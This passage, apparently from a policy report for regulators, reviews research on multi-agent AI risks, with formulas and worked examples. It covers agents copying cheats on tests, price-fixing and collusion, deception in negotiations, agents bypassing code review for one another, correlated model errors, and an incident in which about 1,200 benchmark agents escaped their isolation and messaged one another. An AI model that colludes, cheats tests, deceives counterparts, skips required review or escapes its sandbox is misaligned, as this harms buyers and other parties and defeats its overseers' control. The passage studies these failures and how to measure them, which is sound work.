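| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.5% | 22.0% | 84.5% | 3.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.9% | 20.7% | 94.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.1% | 40.3% | 62.6% | 4.9% |

These are small models, well behind the current leaders, so the method is more useful to a regulator than the figures. The Qwen model was best at keeping rules and passing on information but leaked more than GPT-4.1 mini, though the differences in leakage could be due to chance. A single overall score would hide such patterns.

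The scores for false beliefs are hard to interpret because they partly measure trust, which a team needs. In one task, the false statement is that two services communicate on a particular port. An agent that plans its firewall around that port counts as having adopted the falsehood, although it may have had no reason to doubt the colleague who made the statement. To tell trust from gullibility, a tester could give the agents evidence against the statement and see whether they use it.

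The survival score can also be too high. It measures only the deepest point the string reached, so it can still be 100% if one branch of a group carries the string to the end and three others lose it.

The benchmark also doesn't measure how often a model breaks its rule when no colleague invites it to. Mazumder et al. did vary the pressure on a Llama model, which broke its rule in 6.8% of turns under low pressure, 9.7% under medium and 13.9% under high, but even the lowest level included some pressure. Running the same tasks without the invitations would fill this gap with little extra work.

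### How topology affects the spread

Information was most likely to disappear where several agents' work came together. Mazumder and colleagues compared chains of agents with groups in which several branches feed into one agent. For GPT-4.1 mini, the string vanished in 16% of hand-offs in chains and 33% in merging groups, and for Qwen the rates were 3% and 16%. In about half of the failures in merging groups, the string had reached the merging agent, which then left it out of its summary. The chains and merging groups had different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

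Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of topology better in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They kept the same six agents and removed connections one by one, from a fully connected group down to a chain. They took 500 exam questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and measured how often the group's answer became wrong too. The effect was up to 19% smaller in a chain than in the fully connected group. They then gave one agent the right answer to 500 questions that the group had got wrong. Full connection increased the effect of the right answer by 10.5%.

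Connections between agents spread corrections as well as mistakes, and groups with a moderate number of connections gave the most accurate answers. The agents all ran on GPT-3.5, so the percentages are out of date. Other testers should still copy the design, because a test that plants only errors would always favour cutting connections.

Researchers disagree about whether a central agent helps to contain errors. Xie and colleagues planted one false claim and found that it eventually reached all the agents in a centralised group, 98% in a decentralised one and 92% in a layered one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that central coordination helped to contain errors. The results probably differ because of how the central agent handles the others' work. Kim and colleagues had it cross-check that work before combining it, whereas a central agent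 that simply relays what it receives would pass an error to everyone.

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. They report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced, so regulators should not read them as ratios of failed tasks. Single agents failed 53% of tasks on average, teams of independent agents failed 63% (1.2 times as many), and centrally coordinated teams failed 54%.

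The 17.2 figure does not measure contagion either, because the independent agents never communicated. A program joined their answers together, including the mistakes. The figure is better evidence for the value of checking. Designs in which agents checked one another's work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, while the independent design increased them by 4.6%.

### What a regulator could ask for now

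A regulator could already ask providers to report both the alone rate and the exposed rate. For one of Vaid's models, a provider might report that gpt-4.1 cheated in 9% of 78 runs with no accepted cheat in view and in 86% of 78 runs with one in view. A provider that reported only the first figure would make the model look far safer than it is in a team.

This test takes few resources because it doesn't need a real team of agents. The provider can plant another agent's failure in a shared file and run one live agent at a time, which also makes the runs independent. About 80 runs per group are enough to detect effects as large as those above. For a smaller effect, such as a rise from 5% to 10%, a provider would need about 430 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

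The rates mean little without details of the test, so the regulator should also ask for:

- the exact instructions, which should be the same in every group, since a single sentence moved the cheating rate from about 6% to 44%
- the planted failure, who or what wrote it, and whether the system had accepted it
- a third group that saw only honest work, including honest work that failed
- separate results for each task, with some tasks that the model usually can't solve
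- results on a new task, both in the same conversation and with a fresh agent

If a product's agents build on one another's work over many rounds, these tests won't show how far a failure would spread. The provider should also run the whole group and report the share of agents that fail after each round, with and without the planted failure.

If the provider relies on a reviewer to stop errors and rule-breaking from spreading, the regulator should ask how much good work the reviewer rejects. The AI reviewers that Hu and colleagues tested blocked most cheats, but even the strictest rejected genuine solutions. Most of them let more cheats through when their input showed that the code had passed the tests, so the provider should test the reviewer with exactly the information it will have in deployment.

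The same approach would work for failures other than cheating on tests. After the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, for example, OpenAI could add a group to its test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope. In that group, the model would first see that other agents had exceeded theirs.

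## Measuring collusion and conflict

In the experiments on copied cheating, a program could flag suspicious code. Collusion is harder to recognise, because the same behaviour can be legitimate or harmful. Two booking agents are doing their jobs if they agree to take different slots, but they are colluding if they agree to keep a third company out, and their messages may look much alike in both cases. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* covers cartels that agents negotiate in plain language, collusion through hidden messages, and tacit coordination, in which agents exchange no messages but learn to keep prices high by watching one another. An investigator can read the agreement directly only in the first case.

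Testers also have to distinguish whether agents can collude from whether they do so unprompted. Telling two agents to cheat a third measures capability. To measure propensity, testers give the agents an ordinary goal and an opportunity to collude, without telling them to take it. Party games such as Avalon mainly measure capability, because their rules reward deception.

### The profit gain index

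For prices, testers mostly use the profit gain index, which compares sellers' profits with what they would earn under competition and under a monopoly:

profit gain index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when sellers earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn monopoly profits. Competitive profits here are those earned at prices where no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone. If sellers would earn 100 under competition and 160 as a single monopolist, and they earn 142, the index is (142 − 100) ÷ (160 − 100) = 0.7.

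In a simulation, the tester can calculate the competitive and monopoly prices from the equations for costs and demand. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used a market with four sellers and a cost of 1.00 per unit. The competitive price is 1.33, which gives each seller a profit of 0.08 per round, and the monopoly price is 2.05, which gives each a profit of 0.20. If all four charge 2.05 and one then cuts its price to 1.50, its profit rises to 0.34 and the others' profits fall to 0.08 each. High prices therefore last only if every seller forgoes the extra profit from undercutting the others.

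The index is misleading when prices go too high. If all four sellers charge 3.00, so many buyers leave that each seller earns only 0.034, and the index is −0.40. That looks like fierce competition, although buyers pay far more than a monopolist would charge. Lee also applies the formula to prices, which here gives (3.00 − 1.33) ÷ (2.05 − 1.33) = 2.3. Testers should report both figures.

Researchers can also measure how much collusion harms buyers. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. Li and colleagues report that collusion in ColludeBench, a benchmark for covert collusion, cut consumer surplus from 79.3 to zero. The benchmark covers pricing, auctions, peer review and connections between software services. Over 600 runs, its detector caught all the collusion with no false alarms.

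A loss of the entire surplus is extreme. Even a perfect cartel in Lee's market would leave buyers with about a third of their surplus, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how the tester models demand. The ColludeBench figure also measures only the damage once agents collude, not how often they would choose to collude.

### From pricing programs to language models

A 2020 study by Calvano and co-authors made the index standard in this field. They used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which prices are most profitable. Their programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both then returned to the high price. Other economists objected that companies might never use such programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit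 them. Researchers also disagree about whether the high prices reflect coordination, since they can also arise when programs try too few alternatives.

Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in a similar market and told each agent, in ordinary language, to maximise long-term profit. The agents saw past prices but could not send messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a program. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. The researchers later found the same result with GPT-5.2.

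Small differences between two prompts, neither of which suggested collusion, had a large effect on prices and profits. The prompt that repeated the emphasis on long-term profit led to profits close to the monopoly level. The prompt that mentioned selling more by lowering the price led to lower prices and profits, though both were still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also tested why prices stayed high. They reset a simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars, and resumed the simulation. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices. The agents also tended to respond to a competitor's low price with several rounds of low prices. This pattern is closer to what economists mean by collusion than high prices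 alone.

Sellers can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents (2024)*, two companies could each sell two products, and each company's agent withdrew from the product that the other company could make more cheaply. An authority that looks only for prices that move together could miss this.

More recent models show the same tendency. *Faithful yet Collusive (2026)* reports a median index above 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5, the median was 0.54 with one prompt and 0.36 with another that emphasised competition. Sellers cannot jointly earn more than a monopolist, so a value above 1 suggests that the index was based on prices or used a different benchmark. Each GPT-5 median comes from 1,500 rounds in only five runs. Lee found correlations of 0.75 to 0.99 between different parts of the same run, so five runs are much closer to five observations than to 1,500.

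### Different models in one market

Most pricing experiments use copies of one model, but competing companies may buy from different AI developers. Lee tested four cheap models at minimum reasoning: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds for seven of the combinations. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

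| Sellers | Profit gain index | Average price | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Buyers in the GPT market faced the highest average price in the experiment, but an authority that received only the index for that market would conclude that the market was competitive.

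Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee argues that adding Gemini makes a market more collusive, adding Claude makes it less so, and the market with one of each is significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. But none of the seven effects tested is statistically significant after the standard correction for multiple comparisons. The differences between single-model markets are much better established.

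*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion (2026)* reports more encouraging results. When language models competed with Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 rounds. Prices also fell as the number of sellers rose, from 36% above the competitive level with three language-model agents to 11% with four and 3% with five. Yet Lee's four Claude agents charged over 40% more than the competitive price. More sellers may well help, but a regulator can't assume that four are enough to keep prices competitive.

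Lee's results also raise doubts about what a high index means. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, before any of them had seen a competitor's price. Prices then fell and mostly stayed there. After round 30, when a competitor newly undercut them, these agents cut their own prices only about a fifth of the time. The high prices seem to have come more from high opening prices and a reluctance to change them than from any threat of punishment. Buyers lose just as much, but it would be hard to argue that these agents were enforcing a shared price. A tester can check for enforcement by forcing one seller to cut its price and recording whether the others retaliate and later raise their prices again.

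### When sellers can send messages

Collusion is easier to recognise when agents can talk. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers running on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet colluded more when they could message each other. Oversight could reduce collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure sometimes kept coordinating despite being watched.

The newest evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how models run simulated businesses. In the competitive version of its Vending-Bench, models manage rival vending machines and can email one another. In one test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven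 AI Risks*, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in an earlier test, where Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. In the company's internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

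These tests provide better evidence of propensity than party games do, because the agents came up with price-fixing themselves and the rules of the business did not require it. But counting agreements is not enough, as the broken truces show. A cartel that collapses the next day costs buyers little, so testers should also report what happened to prices after each agreement.

### Collusion inside a team

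Agents in a team are supposed to share a goal, so there is no competitive price to compare them with. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) instead tests whether a subgroup (the coalition) does better than its teammates. The agents schedule meetings, assign software tasks, or move patients and supplies between hospitals.

They first calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. Then:

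coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

If two colluding agents could each have earned 1 more point, and their four teammates could each have earned 4 more, the coalition advantage is 4 − 1 = 3. To calculate this, the tester needs to know which agents might be colluding and needs a task simple enough to work out what every alternative would have earned.

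Overall team performance is not an adequate substitute for measuring collusion directly. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent controlling supplies usually gained an advantage over their colleagues, while the team as a whole did about as well as an honest team.

To test for unprompted collusion, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without telling them to misuse it. They compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. In a third condition, they told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward. A language model, GPT-5.4, also rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

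| Pair with a private channel | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to collude | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Told to maximise its own reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Without instructions, far more models showed a rise in coalition advantage than a clear rise in the rating, so a judge reading only the transcripts could miss pairs that benefited at others' expense. Conversely, some agents planned to collude in their messages but often chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Across models, the ratings and the coalition advantage were, if anything, slightly negatively correlated. Nakamura and colleagues therefore conclude that testers need to examine both messages and actions.

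That conclusion is convincing, but the claim that most models have a propensity to collude is less so. Any rise in advantage counted, however small, and 19 coin tosses would produce at least 11 heads about a third of the time. They would produce 15 or more only about 1% of the time, so the result for the instructed pairs is much stronger.

In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, one agent privately tells another which task it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicates to cover more ground, which is what a good colleague would say. A private channel gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate as well as more secrecy, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two. One solution would be a control group in which the pair gets an equally large extra channel that everyone can read.

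### Offering agents an unfair advantage

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tests more directly whether agents choose to collude, by offering them a tool for collusion that they can refuse. The agents play two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and may lie about them, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a shared river clean, and they can freeze one another for five steps.

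One tool is a private communication channel and the other provides secret strategic hints. The standard offer describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepts must choose a partner, and the partner must also agree. There is no penalty for refusing. Small models received 500 offers of each tool and larger ones received 100.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. But when the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were also sensitive to the wording. Raising ethical concerns reduced acceptance among the larger models to 16% or less.

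The controls make these figures much more informative:

- Fair tools: Qwen accepted every tool that was available to all players on equal terms, so it really did distinguish between fair and unfair offers. Claude refused the fair tools too, which makes its refusal of the unfair ones less impressive.
- Harmless tools with neutral wording: Claude and Qwen accepted these at most 37% of the time, so they were not simply agreeing to anything with a neutral description.
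- No instruction to maximise points: GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel. The eight models with downloadable weights accepted as often as before.

An agent's willingness to collude matters less if it chooses an unwilling partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time and Claude always refused, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance. In a market without Claude, the same willingness could have caused far more harm.

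Zeng and Rudzicz then compared games with and without the tools, using four small models. In Liar's Bar, agents with a private channel challenged other players 31% of the time, compared with 98% without one, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points. About 80% of their messages revealed their cards. In Cleanup, players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river, and their scores levelled off while the alliance kept earning.

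The private-channel results are more useful than the hint results because agents wrote their own messages in the channel, while the Liar's Bar hints told partners not to challenge each other. Both games share a weakness with the party games, though, because the offer came from the game's designer and an agent might reasonably treat it as part of the game. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%. A regulator interested in workplace agents should ask for the same test with a workplace task.

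### Conflict over resources and in negotiations

Conflict is easier to score than collusion when all the agents depend on the same resource. GovSim (2024), which established this kind of test for language models, uses renewable resources, such as fish in a lake. Many models of that time soon used them up.

Agents can exhaust a shared resource by taking only a little more than it can replace. Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to a limit of 100. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, they can catch 50 a month indefinitely, or 600 in a year. If each tries to take 12, the lake falls to 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, and is empty in the third. They catch 160 tonnes in total, so trying to take 20% more each month reduces the year's catch by 73%.

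A tester should report how long the resource lasts, how much the group gets in total and how equally the agents share it. For the last of these, Zeng and Rudzicz use an equality score:

equality = 1 − (sum of the differences between all pairs of players' scores) ÷ (number of players × total score)

Here each pair of players counts once. If four players score 30, 30, 10 and 10, the differences between pairs add up to 80 and the total score is also 80, so equality is 1 − 80 ÷ (4 × 80) = 0.75. In Cleanup, equality was 0.94 without secret tools, 0.79 with hints and 0.67 with a private channel. Equality alone can mislead, since players who ruin the river and all earn the same small amount would get a perfect score.

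Cleanup also shows that conflict and collusion can occur together. Two agents cooperated with each other to compete more effectively with the rest. A tester who looked only at the pair would see their cooperation but miss their competition with the other agents.

In negotiations, conflict often takes the form of deception. In the privacy benchmark MAGPIE, Gemini 2.5 Pro used manipulation in 38.2% of cases. In the more recent 2026 vending tests, Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers, and Claude Fable 5 did much the same. Andon Labs also reports that Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then dictate the competitor's prices.

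This fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that conflict will not fade as models improve. But the vending examples are anecdotes, and they don't show how often current models deceive in negotiations. They are also little evidence of whether current models would preserve a shared resource better than 2024 models. To find out, testers should run GovSim on both.

### Favours that bypass review

Agents sometimes break rules by cooperating, even when they haven't planned to collude. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied coding agents that worked on separate tasks in a shared workspace. Each agent could edit its own files but had to ask a reviewer for changes to anyone else's. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often made changes to their own files for one another, even though they received no reward for helping.

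With four models, such favours occurred in about 59% of runs on a benchmark built for this purpose and in 95% of runs on another adapted from realistic code. In tasks where a favour could damage an absent team's work, about 44% of completed favours did, even though a safe alternative always existed.

These favours meet the definition of collusion, but "conspiracy" is too strong a word for them, because by default the agents did not know about the harm, and a person might do the same for a colleague with a deadline. A tester should therefore record separately whether the agents bypassed a rule, whether anyone was harmed and whether the agents could have known about the harm. A regulator may want to prevent all such favours where review protects patients or bank accounts, but only the harmful ones elsewhere.

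The remedy also differs, since punishing the agents' "intent" makes little sense here. Limiting each agent to the files its current task requires would stop favours altogether, but Choudhury and colleagues point out that it would also block harmless help.

### What a competition authority could infer

Suppose a competition authority runs four companies' pricing agents in a simulated market and gets an index of 0.8. If the agents had ordinary instructions and could not exchange messages, the authority has learned that these agents can reach prices that harm buyers without being told to collude. That would be a good reason to examine the real market more closely and to ask the companies for their agents' instructions and logs.

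The authority could not infer an agreement, which competition law generally requires, from a high index. Lee's Claude agents reached an index of 0.79 without exchanging messages. An index of 0.8 could result from a secret deal, from agents that retaliate against price cuts, or from agents that set high prices at the start and rarely change them. *Market Signal Injection (2026)*, a study of attacks on pricing agents, notes that the index summarises outcomes and does not establish collusive intent.

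The simulation also wouldn't prove that real prices are too high. To calculate the index for a real market, the authority has to estimate what profits would be under competition and under monopoly, and small errors in those estimates can noticeably change the result. In the first example, observed profit was 142 and the index was 0.7. If the true competitive profit is 120 instead of 100, the index falls to (142 − 120) ÷ (160 − 120) = 0.55.

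Comparisons between real markets do not require an estimate of monopoly profit. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is strong evidence that interaction between the programs mattered, but it does not show that the owners agreed on anything.

If agents emailed one another to set a minimum price, as in the vending test, the authority's case would be much closer to an ordinary cartel case. EU law prohibits agreements to fix prices even if the parties later break them, so the agents' failed agreements would matter legally despite their small effect on buyers. The authority would still have to show that the companies are responsible for what their agents agreed.

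The instructions may reveal less than the authority hopes. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both look innocent, so an official who read the one that led to higher prices would probably find nothing wrong. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents (2026)* suggests that regulators may need to examine instructions, written reasoning and agents' responses to past prices, as well as outcomes and code. The authority could rerun the company's agent with slightly reworded instructions and see whether prices fall.

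Companies may find it difficult to argue that they didn't know their agents would collude. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, said in a 2026 speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The speech does not create a legal duty to test, but a company that has run its agent against likely competitors could at least show that it checked for collusion.

Profits are also a poor guide to who raised the price. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high, and its competitors profited by charging slightly less. An authority that went after the most profitable company might therefore pick one that had undercut a competitor's high price.

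If an authority demands changes, it should test whether they work. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors in which telling agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. A promise to add "do not collude" to the prompt is therefore a weak remedy.

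## Measuring correlated failures and incidents in deployed systems

The pricing agents in the previous section raised prices by responding to one another. Agents can also fail together without interacting, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Tests with four or eight agents rarely show how much harm this can cause, so regulators also need large simulations and evidence from deployed agents.

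### When different models make the same mistake

Suppose a bank uses two AI agents to check invoices for fraud, and each misses 10% of the fakes. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fake 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for mistakes that may be correlated:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

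Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With a correlation of 0.5, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. A fake that gets past one agent then has a 55% chance of getting past the other, compared with 10% if the failures were independent.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 between 15 recent models on two sets of questions, and 0.53 between 67 models on maths problems.

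Models that get the same question wrong often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time, though that baseline is rather low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

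People's mistakes are correlated too, though apparently less than models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is only approximate.

Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem of correlated failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

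Buying from different developers may also help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same claims. Pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another way of reading the models' judgments, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The joint failure rate also depends on how often each model fails, so a company that adds a less accurate model for variety may gain nothing.

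Failure rates for pairs of agents don't determine how often three or more agents all fail together. If three agents each fail 10% of the time and every pair fails together 5.5% of the time, all three could fail together anywhere from 1% to 5.5% of the time. Chen found that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. Testers should read such cases by hand, because 17 is a small number and an error in the answer key would look just like a mistake by every model. A regulator that wants to know how often a whole market fails at once should ask for that rate directly.

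If companies judge applicants alike, some people could get no interviews at all. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated companies that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 companies ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. That 20% can include people who were rightly rejected, since 20 perfect screeners would all reject the same 75% of applicants. To measure the harm, a tester has to count the suitable applicants whom every company rejects.

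In real use there is often no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't need one. Both models are given a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake, because one of the claims is false. Counting such cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The measured rate is then 6%, although the real rate is 10%, because the check misses the four pairs in which both models are consistently wrong.

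### The Flash Crash as a precedent

Shared mistakes do more damage when each agent's actions change what the others see. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published the official account that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists that account with their preliminary findings.

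According to the official account, a large investor's program to sell 75,000 stock index futures contracts triggered the May 6 flash crash. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their net holdings rose by only about 200.

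This reselling raised trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9% of volume raises its sales from 900 to 4,500 a minute, even if nobody new wants to buy. The futures' prices began to recover after the exchange paused trading in them for five seconds.

A test of the selling program in a calm market would probably have found nothing wrong. However, the crash is a better example of feedback than of correlated mistakes, because the programs followed different rules.

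The 2010 flash crash was hard to explain. Investigators had detailed trading records but still took almost five months to produce their official account. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader whom that account had not mentioned, and alleged that his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

### Simulated markets of language-model traders

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models traded one asset alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 and then fell to 90. When the models had an accurate estimate of this value, their agreement was useful because it kept the price closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the random traders.

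The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of language models, the average gap between the price and the true value grew to five to seven times the baseline. Neutral comments did not have this effect. But the misleading comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures whether agents follow bad advice. Each market also contained copies of only one model, and the researchers ran each condition only three times.

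More traders do not remove an error that they share. If N agents each have an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

The term divided by N shrinks as agents join, but ρσ² stays the same. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues compared how seven models responded to 64 trading situations, after removing the part of each response that moved the price towards the true value. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for one model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models they combined.

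More capable models also responded more alike, whether or not they came from the same developer. This fits the leaderboard results, but the evidence is weaker than the small p-values suggest, because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models.

Correlated trading is different from herding, in which traders follow the crowd against their own information. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, also cites evidence that models copy analysts' ratings when they can see them. None of the studies in the survey had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents. Less herding is only partly reassuring, because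 a thousand copies of one model could all sell at once without observing one another.

Different kinds of AI can also fail in different ways. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund that could collapse if too many left. Investors that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the early pricing experiments, all left even when the fund was sound. Each collapse during training had made staying look worse, while leaving always brought a small, certain return.

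Language models never left a financially sound fund. But when the fund's survival depended on what the other models did, identical models with identical instructions made different guesses about one another and acted unpredictably. Surprisingly, they acted more alike when each was given slightly different private information about the fund. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a safeguard tested on one kind of agent will work on another.

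### What central banks are testing

A UK parliamentary committee has called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specifically for AI. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor, replied for the Bank in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreeing that stress tests are valuable but describing broader scenario analysis and simulations of herding instead of a dedicated test of firms' agents. Breeden added that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole financial system, but that the risks could grow quickly.

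In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will use a simulated market to compare language-model portfolio managers with rule-based ones and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project page lists no results yet. In a speech that month, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) suggested that the work could also explore whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

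In October, the Bank of England was still considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November, its Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

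The most useful test would probably use the agents that firms plan to deploy. In a conventional stress test, banks calculate their losses in a scenario that supervisors have written. A test of trading agents would have to let the agents' own trades change the scenario, as they did in the Flash Crash. Even then, it would be better at finding possible failures than at estimating how likely they are. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar view among members of the Bank's advisory group on AI, who favoured simulation exercises that explore how things might fail and warned against trying to forecast specific outcomes.

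### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides unusually detailed evidence about a large group of real agents. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack and published their findings on 26 August.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into test software through one specified weakness. About 1,200 of them got around their isolation and sent one another over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

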